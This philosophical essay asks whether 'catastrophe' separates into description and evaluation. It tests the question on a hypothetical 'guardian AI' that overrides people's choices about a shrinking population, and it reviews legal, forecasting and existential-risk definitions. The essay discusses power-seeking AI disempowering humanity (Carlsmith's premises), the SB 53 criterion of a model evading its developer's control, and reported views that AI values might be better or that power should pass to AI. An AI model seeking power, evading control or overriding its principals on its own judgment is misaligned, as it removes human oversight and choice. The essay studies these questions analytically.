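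Simon Blackburn doubted that most supposedly thick words contain any particular evaluation. "Frugal" is often praise, but it is a criticism of someone whose job is to dispense hospitality. If speakers supply the attitude themselves, the word's meaning contains no evaluation to separate out. This argument seems less promising for "catastrophe", which is hardly ever praise. Blackburn also argued that people need to separate description from attitude in order to criticise a concept. When men call adult women "cute", he wrote, they are reacting with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening appearance, and a critic needs to object to the reaction while agreeing about the appearance. Philosophers who think the two parts are inseparable can probably allow this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because they can accept that the word implies something about appearance and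 deny that anything of that kind merits admiration in an adult. A critic of the guardian AI could similarly accept that the population will fall by 99 per cent and deny that the fall merits horror.

The other separabilists mostly accept premise 2. They reject premise 1, or rather the assumption behind it, that a separable description must have the same extension as the word. The phrase "winning ticket", for example, has two separable parts, but "ticket" also covers losing tickets, so someone who knows only what a ticket is cannot pick out the winning ones. If thick concepts work like this, an outsider who grasped only the description would fail to pick out what the concept applies to, as McDowell predicted, even though the concept has separable parts.

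Stephan Burton's 1992 version analyses a thick word as "good (or bad) in virtue of some particular instance of" a described property. On this analysis, a selfish act is bad in a certain way because of this particular instance of putting oneself first, though other instances might not be bad. For example, taking a benefit that would otherwise go to two others might not be selfish, while taking it from seven might be. Elstein and Hurka point out that Burton denies there is any narrower property that all the bad instances share and the others lack. He therefore gives up the principle that whatever makes one thing good makes anything just like it in that respect good. On his view, two population declines could both have any property someone named, and only one of them be a catastrophe. Burton also has to explain how speakers know which details of an instance matter. If they need to understand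 "selfish" already, the analysis is circular.

Brent Kyle (2020) treats thick concepts as thin concepts with something added, much as "ready" can mean ready for work or ready to party. "Kind" might mean good to someone as an end, and "courageous" might mean true to a good cause despite risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that many reckless acts also seem to fit this description of "courageous", so the sketch needs refining. "Catastrophe" might expand "bad" into something like "bad for a great many people through what it destroys". As with Burton's proposal, the thin part helps determine which cases the concept covers, so Kyle doesn't need a neutral description that covers the same cases.

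### Elstein and Hurka's two patterns

Elstein and Hurka grant that evaluation helps determine what the important thick concepts apply to, and they describe two ways it could do this while remaining a distinct part of each concept.

The descriptive part of a concept can be incomplete. An egalitarian might think that a just distribution of happiness is an equal one, while a rival thinks it is one proportioned to merit. If "just" meant "equal, and good for being so" to one and "proportioned to merit, and good for being so" to the other, they would be using different concepts. But they seem to disagree about how to apply the same concept. Elstein and Hurka therefore propose that "x is distributively just" means roughly that x is good, and that x has certain properties as a distribution, which the meaning doesn't specify, that make any distribution with those properties good. This description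 makes it a mistake to call helping a stranger "distributively just", because helping a stranger isn't a distribution. But to know which distributions are just, a person has to know which properties make distributions good.

Jonathan Dancy objected that any descriptive meaning, however slight, could be the whole meaning of some word. Elstein and Hurka accept this but say that it would be a different word from the evaluative one. For example, a word with only the descriptive part of "distributively just" would apply to all distributions, including unjust ones.

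A concept can also have an evaluation inside its description. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous, but someone who resists a robber's demand for "a nickel or your life" is foolhardy. Both risk death, but preserving Greek civilisation was worth far more than a nickel. Elstein and Hurka therefore analyse a courageous act as a good one in which someone accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm, where this makes any such act good. The verdict that the act is good is a global evaluation, because it applies to everything that falls under the concept. The reference to greater goods is an embedded evaluation, which applies to the act's aim. People could judge that Greek civilisation was worth preserving even if no one had threatened it and no one had needed courage.

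We can also answer Putnam by embedding an evaluation in the definition of cruelty. If cruelty means causing some *evil*, out of desire for it or indifference to it, then the surgeons were not cruel, but the person who ruined a young talent was, provided that wasting a talent is an evil.

Elstein and Hurka claim only to have answered one argument, and inseparability may still be true. Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas suggest that being brutal is a way of being bad, just as being red is a way of being coloured. Nobody can define "red" as "coloured" plus some feature other than redness, so on their view we shouldn't expect to define "brutal" as "bad" plus a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the analogy is imperfect, because nothing can be red and yellow all over, but an action can be both selfish and brutal. Their view is still a coherent alternative, and the case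 for separability depends on how well particular analyses work.

### An analysis of "catastrophe"

"Catastrophe" seems to need both an incomplete description and an embedded evaluation. An analysis in the style of Elstein and Hurka would be:

To call an event a catastrophe is to say that it involves great loss, that it is extremely bad, and that the losses give it certain properties that make any event that has them extremely bad. The definition does not specify what those properties are.

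The global evaluation in "catastrophe" is "extremely bad". This has to mean extremely bad in some important way, because people can be glad on balance that a catastrophe happened, as admirers of Napier's architecture may be. The embedded evaluation is "loss". The word has neutral uses, as in "heat loss", but here it means losing something worth having, which is why the fire in the library counts as a catastrophe and the end of smallpox does not. People can recognise a loss, such as a broken cup or a missed friendship, without having the concept of a catastrophe.

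Without the evaluative phrase "extremely bad" and the clause explaining what makes events extremely bad, the analysis reduces to "event of great loss". This is too broad, because it would include a fall in share prices that halved the fortunes of a few people who remained billionaires. If "loss" is removed too, the remainder is something like "event in which a great deal of something ceases to exist". Snow melting across a continent in spring, the death of the locusts and the end of smallpox all fit that description.

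The description left after removing the evaluation from "catastrophe" still excludes some things, such as a tactless remark or a slight delay, and a scientist could check whether it applies. This gives some support to the view that the two parts can be separated. But the description is far too broad to replace "catastrophe", because no one could use it to tell a famine from a thaw.

To get a more useful neutral remainder, a separabilist could replace "loss" with a list, such as deaths, destroyed homes and ruined harvests. The list would be descriptive and would work for most floods and wars. However, people would choose its items because they think them bad, and it would omit any kind of loss they hadn't considered. Foot could answer that the choice isn't arbitrary, since everyone needs food, shelter and health. That seems right for the items everyone would list, but it helps less in deciding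 whether to include ancient books, languages or the number of people who will ever live.

### The shrinking population under the analysis

The descriptive part of "catastrophe" clearly applies to the shrinking population if a 200-year process counts as an event, but there may be no definite answer to whether it does. Elstein and Hurka find similar vagueness in "distributively just". When a utilitarian calls whatever distribution produces the most happiness "just", some people take this as a rival theory of justice, while others think the utilitarian has abandoned the idea of justice.

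It is harder to say whether the decline is a great loss. On one view, a world with fewer happy lives contains less of something valuable, so the loss is enormous. On another, a loss has to be a loss to someone, and people who are never born lose nothing. People who are born might still lose something. If each generation is half the size of the last and everyone lives to 90, then for every person under 30 there will be two aged 30 to 60 and four over 60, so about 57 per cent of the population will be over 60. That could mean hard work for the young and poor care for the old, or it could matter little if machines did most of the work. The proportions can be calculated, but someone has to judge whether people who knowingly accepted them lose by living with them, and how much.

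People who agree that something is a great loss could still disagree about which properties make such a loss extremely bad. The guardian AI might treat the size of the loss as enough, while its critics might hold that a loss is extremely bad only if it falls on people who did not choose it. The analysis allows both positions, just as the analysis of justice allows both equality and merit. The AI and its critics would therefore share the concept of catastrophe and disagree about its application, so it would be a poor reply for either to say that the other just means something different by "catastrophe".

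Replacing "catastrophe" with "risk" would not avoid these judgments. Niklas Möller has argued that "risk" and "safety" are themselves thick concepts. On a common technical definition, a risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Calling something a harm is an evaluation, and so is ranking harms by severity. Two engineers might agree that a dam has a one in a thousand chance of flooding an uninhabited valley, and that the flood would make a rare orchid extinct. If only one of them thinks the extinction would be a grave harm, they will disagree about the size of the risk.

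### What each view predicts about an AI that learned the word from text

Suppose an AI has learned from a vast amount of human writing which things people call catastrophes, but is indifferent to whether anything valuable is lost. In McDowell's terms, it is an outsider. The views described above imply different predictions about how it would use the word in new cases.

If Hare is right, an AI could learn to use "catastrophe" very well from its training text. The catastrophes described there would share neutral features, perhaps too complicated for anyone to state, and the AI could apply the word to new cases by tracking those features. On Blackburn's view, the task would be similar, except that the AI would have to learn each speaker's attitude separately from the description.

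McDowell and Williams's argument requires understanding the outlook behind the word "catastrophe", and an indifferent AI could still understand it. Their argument therefore does not imply that such an AI must fail, though it is sometimes read that way. Besides labelled examples, human writing includes obituaries, arguments about what to rebuild first, and explanations of why a loss mattered. An AI that could reconstruct the outlook from all this could, like Williams's anthropologist, apply the word correctly without sharing the outlook. An AI that had only matched new events to old ones by size, speed and death toll would misapply the word as soon as it met a new kind of loss.

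On an analysis in the style of Elstein and Hurka, an indifferent AI could also succeed in one sense. They distinguish the intended extension of a thick word, which depends on what its users believe is good or bad, from its actual extension, which depends on what *is* good or bad. The AI could learn the intended extension of "catastrophe" from facts about which losses people consider extremely bad. But if most of the writers it learned from ignored losses that fell on some group, the AI would ignore those losses too. Its use of the word would match theirs, and both could be mistaken. Kyle's view has much the same consequence, since the AI would need to know what counts as bad. Burton's view gives less reason for optimism about learning from examples, because if no general property separates the bad instances from the others, no collection of past cases guarantees the right answer about the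 next one.

These predictions would be difficult to test by watching an AI use the word well. The AI might succeed by relying on neutral similarities, as Hare would expect, or on what it had learned about human evaluations, as McDowell would. A better experiment would train a system only on neutral descriptions of past events and then ask it about new kinds of loss. Even then, a failure might just mean that the system had seen too few examples.

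The predictions differ in cases like the shrinking population, which resembles the worst plagues in history in the size of the fall and the falling birth rates of many rich countries in its cause. If Hare is right, some neutral feature of past usage determines which resemblance matters, whereas if McDowell is right, the AI can tell only by understanding what was so terrible about the plagues. If the analysis above is right, there may be no settled usage for the AI to learn, because the people who wrote its training text disagree about whether a smaller humanity would be a loss.

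## Do the definitions used in AI risk work remove the evaluation?

People who write laws or run forecasting tournaments need a definition of "catastrophe" before everyone agrees on what counts as one, so they stipulate one, usually with numbers in it. If the definition contains no evaluative terms, people can apply it just by counting, and a guardian AI could use it without judging whether a smaller human population is a loss.

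### Legal thresholds

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, applies to companies that train the most powerful AI models. The text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" rather than "catastrophe". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of the following:

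- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set the threshold at 100 people. The governor signed an amended version in December 2025, and Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds that its definition of catastrophic risk is now identical to California's. An incident that killed 75 people would have fallen below New York's original threshold but is above the current one. The threshold changed without any new discovery about how bad 75 deaths are, presumably because New York wanted to spare companies from having to meet two different standards.

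AI companies choose thresholds too. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The companies' own definitions of the worst harms can differ from the law's. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI used "severe harm" to mean the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An accident that killed 500 people would be large enough to count as "catastrophic" under SB 53 but too small to count as "severe" under OpenAI's definition.

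The value judgments used to set a threshold don't make applying it evaluative. When a council sets a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, it weighs children's lives against drivers' time. A police officer with a radar gun only has to measure a car's speed, and could do so accurately while thinking the limit is absurd. Similarly, a coroner could establish that an incident killed 51 people without any view on whether 50 deaths was the right threshold.

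The value judgments in SB 53 are fairly easy to find. The law counts a serious injury the same as a death. It also treats 51 deaths and slightly over $1 billion of damage as legally alike, which implies a rate of about $20 million per death, although the legislators may not have intended one.

Other choices concern what to leave out. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, so a cyberattack that cut the stock market's value by $100 billion might not qualify. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government and from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form. If a lawful federal operation used an AI system that killed 60 people, the deaths would not count as the result of a catastrophic risk under the Act. California's legislators may have thought that a state law was the wrong way to regulate the federal government,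 rather than that such deaths were less bad. A legal definition can therefore depend on judgments about who should regulate what, as well as about how bad things are.

Applying the definition also takes some evaluation, because not all of its terms are as clear as "50 people". AGORA's text of the Act does not define "serious injury". Foot argued that a doctor can establish an injury by ordinary examination, but a court would still have to decide whether 51 broken wrists are serious, or whether severe psychological trauma is an injury at all. Judges may settle these questions by following precedent, in which case earlier judges will have done most of the evaluation. "Meaningful" human oversight raises similar difficulties.

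Market prices can leave out things people value, even if money looks easier to measure. A fire that destroyed a people's ancient literature might do far less than $1 billion of damage at market prices. The $1 billion threshold will also be worth less each year as prices rise. The Act requires California's Department of Technology to advise annually on whether to update its definitions of the models and companies covered, but it does not require the same review for "catastrophic risk".

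The shrinking population is not a catastrophic risk under either state's law, because the custom kills no one and no AI model causes it. This settles a legal question, but people who think the decline is terrible will reply that the legislators wrote the definitions with weapons and cyberattacks in mind.

### Forecasting thresholds

Forecasters need exact definitions because somebody must decide who was right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humans within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

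The choice between these two thresholds greatly changes the estimates. Rose Hadshar reports, in a summary written with the institute, that the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction. The median AI expert gave 12 per cent and 3 per cent. Calling all four figures "the risk of catastrophe from AI" would confuse the disagreement between the two groups with the difference between the two thresholds.

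Hadshar also lists earlier estimates of catastrophic risk from AI, which used other thresholds. One was a 5 per cent chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people by 2100. Another was a roughly 14 per cent chance that AI systems would seek power in unintended ways by 2070 and do damage on the order of $1 trillion. A disaster that cost $1 trillion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe only by the last of these thresholds.

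Even a threshold with no evaluative words relies on a shared understanding of its purpose. Ordinary deaths over five years come to less than 4 per cent of humanity. In the shrinking population, with its many old people, the figure would be about 12.5 per cent if everyone lived to exactly 90. Read literally, "more than 10 per cent of humans die within five years" would make every five-year period in that population a catastrophe. The tournament's questions avoided this by asking about deaths from particular causes, such as AI or nuclear weapons. That condition is descriptive, but it is there because the organisers were not worried about deaths from old age at 90.

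### Definitions of existential catastrophe

Researchers who study the worst possible outcomes often use the term "existential catastrophe". It covers human extinction and events that would be about as bad, such as a permanent world dictatorship. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) surveys ways of defining the term by extinction, lost value, lost expected value and lost potential.

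An existential catastrophe could be defined as the end of the human species. Greaves revises this to the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". The extinction has to be premature because humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe can no longer support life. The definition refers to intelligent, sentient life instead of humans because it need not be a catastrophe if humans evolved into another species or other beings replaced them, provided the successors had the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter so much.

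Greaves classes this definition as purely descriptive, which is right if "premature" only means earlier than some stated date. But if it means "sooner than would be best", applying the definition requires a value judgment. "Intelligent" and "sentient" are more clearly descriptive, although Greaves chose them because they pick out what is morally important about humans. The definition is too narrow for her purposes, since it doesn't cover the permanent dictatorship. Some people also doubt that extinction would be very bad, perhaps because they give great weight to preventing suffering or to the harm humans do to animals.

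Another definition counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. This definition is openly evaluative, and it makes catastrophes hard to recognise because whether an event qualifies depends on everything that follows. Greaves imagines helping someone across a road. The delay slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of their descendants becomes a permanent world dictator. By this definition, helping the pedestrian was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this arguably a little strange but thinks it may be the right result, since nobody could have known what would happen and the label doesn't settle whether to help pedestrians.

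**Lost expected value.** Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. If an event makes terrible futures much more likely, it lowers expected value at once, whatever happens later. Greaves's formula counts an event *C* as an existential catastrophe if

E[*V*, *p*] − E[*V*, *p*<sub>C</sub>] > α × (E[*V*, *p*] − E[*V*, *p*<sub>X</sub>]).

Here *V* gives the value of each possible future, and *p* gives the probabilities that the available evidence supports. *p*<sub>C</sub> gives the probabilities if *C* happened, and *p*<sub>X</sub> gives them if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The left side is the expected value that *C* would destroy. The bracket on the right is the expected value that immediate extinction would destroy, and α is the fraction of it that an event must destroy to qualify. Greaves suggests that α might be 90 per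 cent, but that 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

*p*<sub>C</sub> describes what *C* would cause, not just what we should believe on learning that *C* has happened. In one of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship secretly makes itself permanent, and the public finds out later. The discovery is very bad news, but the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over. Likewise, suppose a reliable poll shows that people will never give up the custom of having smaller generations. If we simply updated on the poll, our estimate of humanity's future might fall so far that the poll itself would count as a catastrophe. Greaves's formula avoids this because taking a poll doesn't make the custom permanent.

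The formula makes the evaluation explicit instead of removing it. Forecasts determine the probabilities, and values determine *V* (though *V* could also represent somebody's preferences). Neither forecasts nor values determine the fraction α, so two people could agree about how likely every future is and how good each would be, and still disagree about whether a loss of 70 per cent is large enough to be called a catastrophe. Greaves does not regard this as a defect, because the ordinary concept of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

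The most common definitions refer to lost potential. Nick Bostrom's definition, as Greaves adapts it from a 2013 paper, covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice* (2020) is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord leaves out the evaluative word "desirable", but his definition needs the same idea, because humanity now has the potential to fight a nuclear war, and permanently losing that potential would not be a catastrophe.

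Greaves concludes that "potential" is best understood as expected value, which makes Ord's and Bostrom's definitions equivalent to the one above. Greaves also considers two other readings. The first is the value of the best future that is still possible. Almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible, so on this reading a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown would leave humanity's potential intact. The second is the expected value of the future if humanity acted as well as it could. This assumes away the cases that cause concern, such as a dictatorship that lasts because people do not act well.

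### Four definitions applied to the shrinking population

In the table, the population is assumed to reach 80 million people, all with good lives. In "lost potential", "potential" means the best future still possible, which is the meaning that differs most from expected value.

| Definition | Is the decline an existential catastrophe? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction | No, unless the halving continues. Extinction would then follow about 1,000 years after the custom began. | Almost entirely facts, once "premature" has a date |
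| Lost value | Yes, if numbers never recover and additional good lives make the future better. No, if only the average quality of life matters. | How long the decline lasts, and whether a smaller population is worse |
| Lost expected value | It depends on the chance of recovery, even for someone who thinks additional good lives matter. | The probabilities, the value of additional lives, and α |
| Lost potential | Probably not, because 80 million people could still become many billions. | Which futures remain possible, and which of them is best |

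To see how much the chance of recovery matters, suppose the value of the future is proportional to the number of good lives in it. If a future with 8 billion people at a time is worth 100 and immediate extinction is worth 0, a future with a permanent population of 80 million is worth 1. If the population has a 30 per cent chance of soon recovering fully, the expected value is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 1 = 30.7, so the custom destroys about 69 per cent of the value at stake. That loss is an existential catastrophe if α is 50 per cent, but not if it is 90 per cent.

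"Soon" can be a long time on this scale. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, a decline and recovery lasting a thousand years would reduce the total value by at most about 0.1%. A guardian AI that called the decline an existential catastrophe would therefore need to hold that additional lives matter and also have good evidence that the decline would be permanent.

### Replacing evaluative words with descriptions

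Ord and his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. Scientists sometimes avoid openly evaluative terms, so they might be more willing to discuss existential catastrophe if its definition contained none. A descriptive definition would also apply differently when people's values conflict.

Greaves is not convinced. Scientists could leave the general concept evaluative and study particular events that seem to fall under it, such as an AI-enabled dictatorship, in more neutral terms. Conflicting values can also cause disagreement under either kind of definition. People who share a descriptive definition can agree about which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are, while people who share an evaluative one agree that such events are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. Greaves sees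 no clear advantage in either arrangement. The guardian AI has to defend its values under both definitions, and only the timing differs. It has to do so before it calls the decline a catastrophe if the definition is evaluative, and afterwards, when it justifies the override, if the definition is descriptive.

She does see a use for adding descriptions to an evaluative definition. Someone who starts with "event that destroys most of the expected value of the future" can ask which real events would do that, then write a definition that picks them out by their descriptive features. This directs attention to the cases that matter most. But the new definition is narrower than the original, and the choice of features depends on the writer's beliefs about both facts and values. Anyone with different beliefs may find that the definition picks out the wrong events.

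Greaves illustrates this with the condition that a loss must be permanent. A powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people this century, more than the expected number who will live after 2200, and tortures them all their lives. Then the sadist dies, and by 2200 the world is back to normal. This could be as bad as extinction, but it is not a permanent loss in the relevant sense. Greaves thinks it may be reasonable to exclude the case, because nothing like it is a realistic concern. That seems sensible for researchers, who can change their definition if the world changes. Excluding such cases would be riskier for a guardian AI with a fixed definition, because it would have to deal with events that its designers had not imagined.

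A forecasting project in April and May 2023 shows both the benefit and the drawback of going further. The project's paper, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines existential catastrophe almost entirely in numbers. Either humanity goes extinct, or one of two conditions begins before 2100 and lasts for at least a million years: world economic output below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, or a population below 1 million. The shrinking population doesn't qualify, because even if the halving never stopped, the population would take almost 400 years to fall below 1 million.

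The definition made it hard to mistake a disagreement about values for one about risk. Eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven who were sceptical spent eight weeks on the question. At the end, the median concerned participant gave AI a 20 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12 per cent. People can let their values influence their predictions, but the participants were not asked to judge how bad anything was, so they must have disagreed mostly about what will happen.

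A world dictatorship that kept 8 billion people in misery forever would not meet this definition, as long as the people produced enough. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population because of AI systems with the wrong goals, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The two groups' estimates were much closer for these outcomes, at 40 per cent and 30 per cent. Part of the convergence came from the longer period rather than the broader definition, since the sceptics expected most changes to happen later.

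A well-being score is partly descriptive and partly evaluative. A survey can establish what number people give their lives, but judging that a score below 4 makes the future terrible is an evaluation. Many people would still call a dictatorship a catastrophe if it trained its subjects to report a 7, even though that score is above the threshold.

### A value judgment inside a forecast

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks the danger into six premises. Each premise is given a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) compares his estimates with those a group of superforecasters later made for the same premises.

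| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the uses of power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
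| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The first five premises are forecasts, though "attractive" and "damage" have some evaluative content. The last takes it as given that humanity has permanently lost power and asks whether this is an existential catastrophe. If Carlsmith replaced only his last answer with the superforecasters' 40 per cent, his total would fall from about 5.1 to 2.2 per cent. That is a large change, but replacing only his answer about disempowerment would reduce the total much further, to about 0.6 per cent. So most of the disagreement would remain if everyone agreed about the final premise. (The superforecasters' direct estimate of the overall risk was 1 per cent. Medians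 for separate questions need not multiply to the median answer for the whole.)

Carlsmith writes that the last premise seems to him substantially a matter of philosophy or ethics rather than empirical forecasting, which makes him less inclined to defer to the superforecasters. That would be reasonable if the premise were purely evaluative, because a good record of predicting elections and wars is little evidence of good judgment about what makes the future worth having.

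The superforecasters disagreed with one another about Carlsmith's last premise at least as much as they disagreed with him. He published the forecasts that 21 of them made separately, before any discussion. Twenty gave a clear number for this premise. Nine of these said 95 per cent or more, and seven said 20 per cent or less. The median was 76.5 per cent overall, 20 per cent among the ten with expertise in AI, and 96.5 per cent among the other ten. By May 2023, after they had debated the questions and more forecasters had joined, the median was 40 per cent. Because the group had changed, it is hard to know how many people changed their minds. Answers this far apart may mean that some forecasters were picturing quite different futures, or understood "existential catastrophe" differently.

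A low answer can have factual reasons. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, an earlier reviewer, Aschenbrenner (2021), put the chance at about half. He argued that people would fight hard to stop an AI with terrible goals, and would probably succeed. The AI systems that did gain power would therefore tend to have goals that were only slightly wrong. For example, an AI might maximise economic output and neglect opera. He compared the likely result to a victory for a political party one dislikes.

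Carlsmith replied that people would usually have wanted to stop the takeover but been unable to. He also expected that an AI that pushed economic output to extremes would break the present connection between output and human welfare. Most of this exchange is about the facts of which systems would gain power and what the world would be like if they did. Superforecasters might well have useful opinions on those questions, so Carlsmith's reason for not deferring to them applies to only part of the premise.

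Aschenbrenner also argued that an AI might have better values than humans. He pointed out that evolution, though a crude process, produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, and he suggested that a more intelligent system might be more likely to know what is right. Carlsmith doubted that intelligence leads to any particular values, and thought that the right values for humans to pursue depend closely on what humans happen to care about. Which goals a training process will produce is a factual question, but whether they would be better than ours is an evaluative one that depends on a disputed question about what makes any values the right ones.

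The two also differed about the alternative. Aschenbrenner thought that an AI devoted to economic output might do better than present human society, for instance by settling space. Carlsmith was more optimistic about humans, but he granted that enough pessimism about human civilisation would change how much seemed to be at stake. Expectations also matter under Greaves's definition, because whether an event destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future depends on what we would expect without it, and two people with the same values may expect very different things.

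A simplified case shows why we can't tell the source of the disagreement from the numbers. Suppose that an AI that has taken power will either fill the world with machines that click on websites, maximise economic output with some harm to culture, or look after people well. Ann and Ben both think that only the first outcome would be an existential catastrophe. If Ann gives it a probability of 95 per cent and Ben gives it 40 per cent, their answers to the last premise match Carlsmith's and the superforecasters', and they disagree only about facts. Now suppose that they both give 40 per cent to the first outcome, 55 per cent to the second and 5 per cent to the third, but Ann thinks the second would be a catastrophe too. Their answers are again 95 and 40 per cent, but they disagree only about values.

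Other reviews of Carlsmith's report show that people can doubt that AI will permanently disempower humans without doubting that this would be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad put the overall risk at 0.00002 per cent, far below the superforecasters' estimate, because he thought disempowerment very unlikely. But he gave 98 per cent to the last premise, that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Christian Tarsney, also a philosopher, gave that premise 80 per cent and thought it plausible that humans in such a scenario should have handed power to the AI systems but had failed to. This moral reason for doubt would remain even if everyone agreed about what the systems would do.

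Forecasters could separate the factual part from the evaluative part by estimating the probability of several described futures and then judging how bad each would be. Rosenberg and colleagues did something close to the first step when they asked participants for the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the future. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. The researchers noted that not all participants would necessarily regard this displacement as a bad outcome.

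More recent work has also replaced the evaluative judgment with a number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts and superforecasters thought that a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. The question specified a minimum number of deaths, so forecasters could answer it without deciding whether people who were alive and comfortable, but had permanently lost control of their future, had suffered an existential catastrophe.

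## Is "catastrophic by someone's preferences" a factual claim?

Forecasters make "catastrophe" checkable by replacing it with a number. Another way to make it checkable is to say whose preferences count. On this preference-relative reading, "the decline would be catastrophic" means that it would be catastrophic by the preferences of a named person or group. Whether this is true depends on what the outcome would be like and what those people prefer, which both look like matters of fact.

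Ordinary speech has a similar construction. A peasant who celebrated a land reform can truly say that it was a catastrophe for the landlords, and can add "but I'm not saying anything negative about it" without obvious contradiction. However, "for the landlords" usually refers to the landlords' own interests, while people can have preferences about anything. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "welfare preferences", which concern a person's own life, from all-things-considered preferences, which include social and moral concerns. The burning of a foreign library could be catastrophic by a scholar's all-things-considered preferences without affecting the scholar's own life.

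### Reporting a valuation without sharing it

Hare called something close to this the "inverted commas" use of a value word, in which a speaker reports a valuation without sharing it. He needed this use to defend his theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he held that anyone who sincerely agrees that a person ought to do something has an overriding desire that the person do it. Yet people often admit they ought to do something and don't even try. One of Hare's explanations was that they may be using "ought" in a weakened sense that no longer prescribes anything. He thought that people who care nothing for morality use moral words only in inverted commas, so by "wrong" they mean roughly "what others call wrong".

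According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*, Foot disagreed and thought that a shameless person could make a complete moral judgment without endorsing the norms behind it. Hare replied that shamelessness is probably a rejection of conventional morality, and that such cases are somehow nonstandard. The same question arises for an AI that is indifferent to human losses but applies the word "catastrophe" accurately. Hare would presumably read the AI's word as if it were in inverted commas, while Foot might accept the AI's judgment as an ordinary one.

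The inverted-commas use and the preference-relative reading can give different answers, because people don't always call things what their preferences would suggest. Villagers who dread losing their only spring more than anything might call the loss God's will and refuse to call it a catastrophe. On the preference-relative reading, whether the loss is catastrophic depends on how bad it is by their preferences, whatever they call it.

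### A formal definition

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give a mathematical version of the preference-relative reading. They wanted to distinguish catastrophes from merely suboptimal results in theorems about AI systems with the wrong goals. They use "catastrophic" to mean catastrophic from the perspective of the AI's designer.

Their model has a designer, an agent that the designer may or may not deploy, and an environment that passes from one state to the next. The endless sequence of states is a trajectory. A reward function *r* represents the designer's preferences by giving each state a number, and a discount factor γ, below 1, makes later states count for less. A trajectory that passes through the states *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on has the return

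*r*(*s*₁) + γ*r*(*s*₂) + γ²*r*(*s*₃) + …

The designer prefers trajectories with higher returns and, when the future is uncertain, options with higher expected returns. Marklund and colleagues call expected return "value."

The baseline value is the value if the designer deploys no agent. An agent that does worse than this has done harm, but possibly very little, like a robot that knocks over a vase. To measure the degree of harm, the definition needs a second, lower reference point. The worst possible outcome would be too low, because only a malicious agent would aim for it. The usual worry is that an AI will do damage while pursuing some other goal, much as people who cut down a rainforest harm its animals without setting out to torture them.

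For the lower point, Marklund and colleagues use the orthogonal value, the value of a trajectory unrelated to the designer's preferences. Formally, the trajectory is random, statistically independent of the reward function, and has the simplest distribution, the one the shortest computer program can describe. For example, a very simple distribution might pick each state at random from all possible states, or fill the world with empty space and leave it that way.

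An agent's performance *V* is then η-catastrophic if

*V* ≤ η·*V*(orthogonal) + (1 − η)·*V*(baseline),

where η is a number between 0 and 1. It is the share of the gap between the two reference points that the agent must destroy, much like the fraction α in Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe. The right side is also the value of a gamble that gives the orthogonal trajectory with probability η and the baseline otherwise. At η = 0.5, therefore, deploying the agent is catastrophic if the designer would like a coin toss between those two at least as much. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, would not change the answer, so the result does not depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

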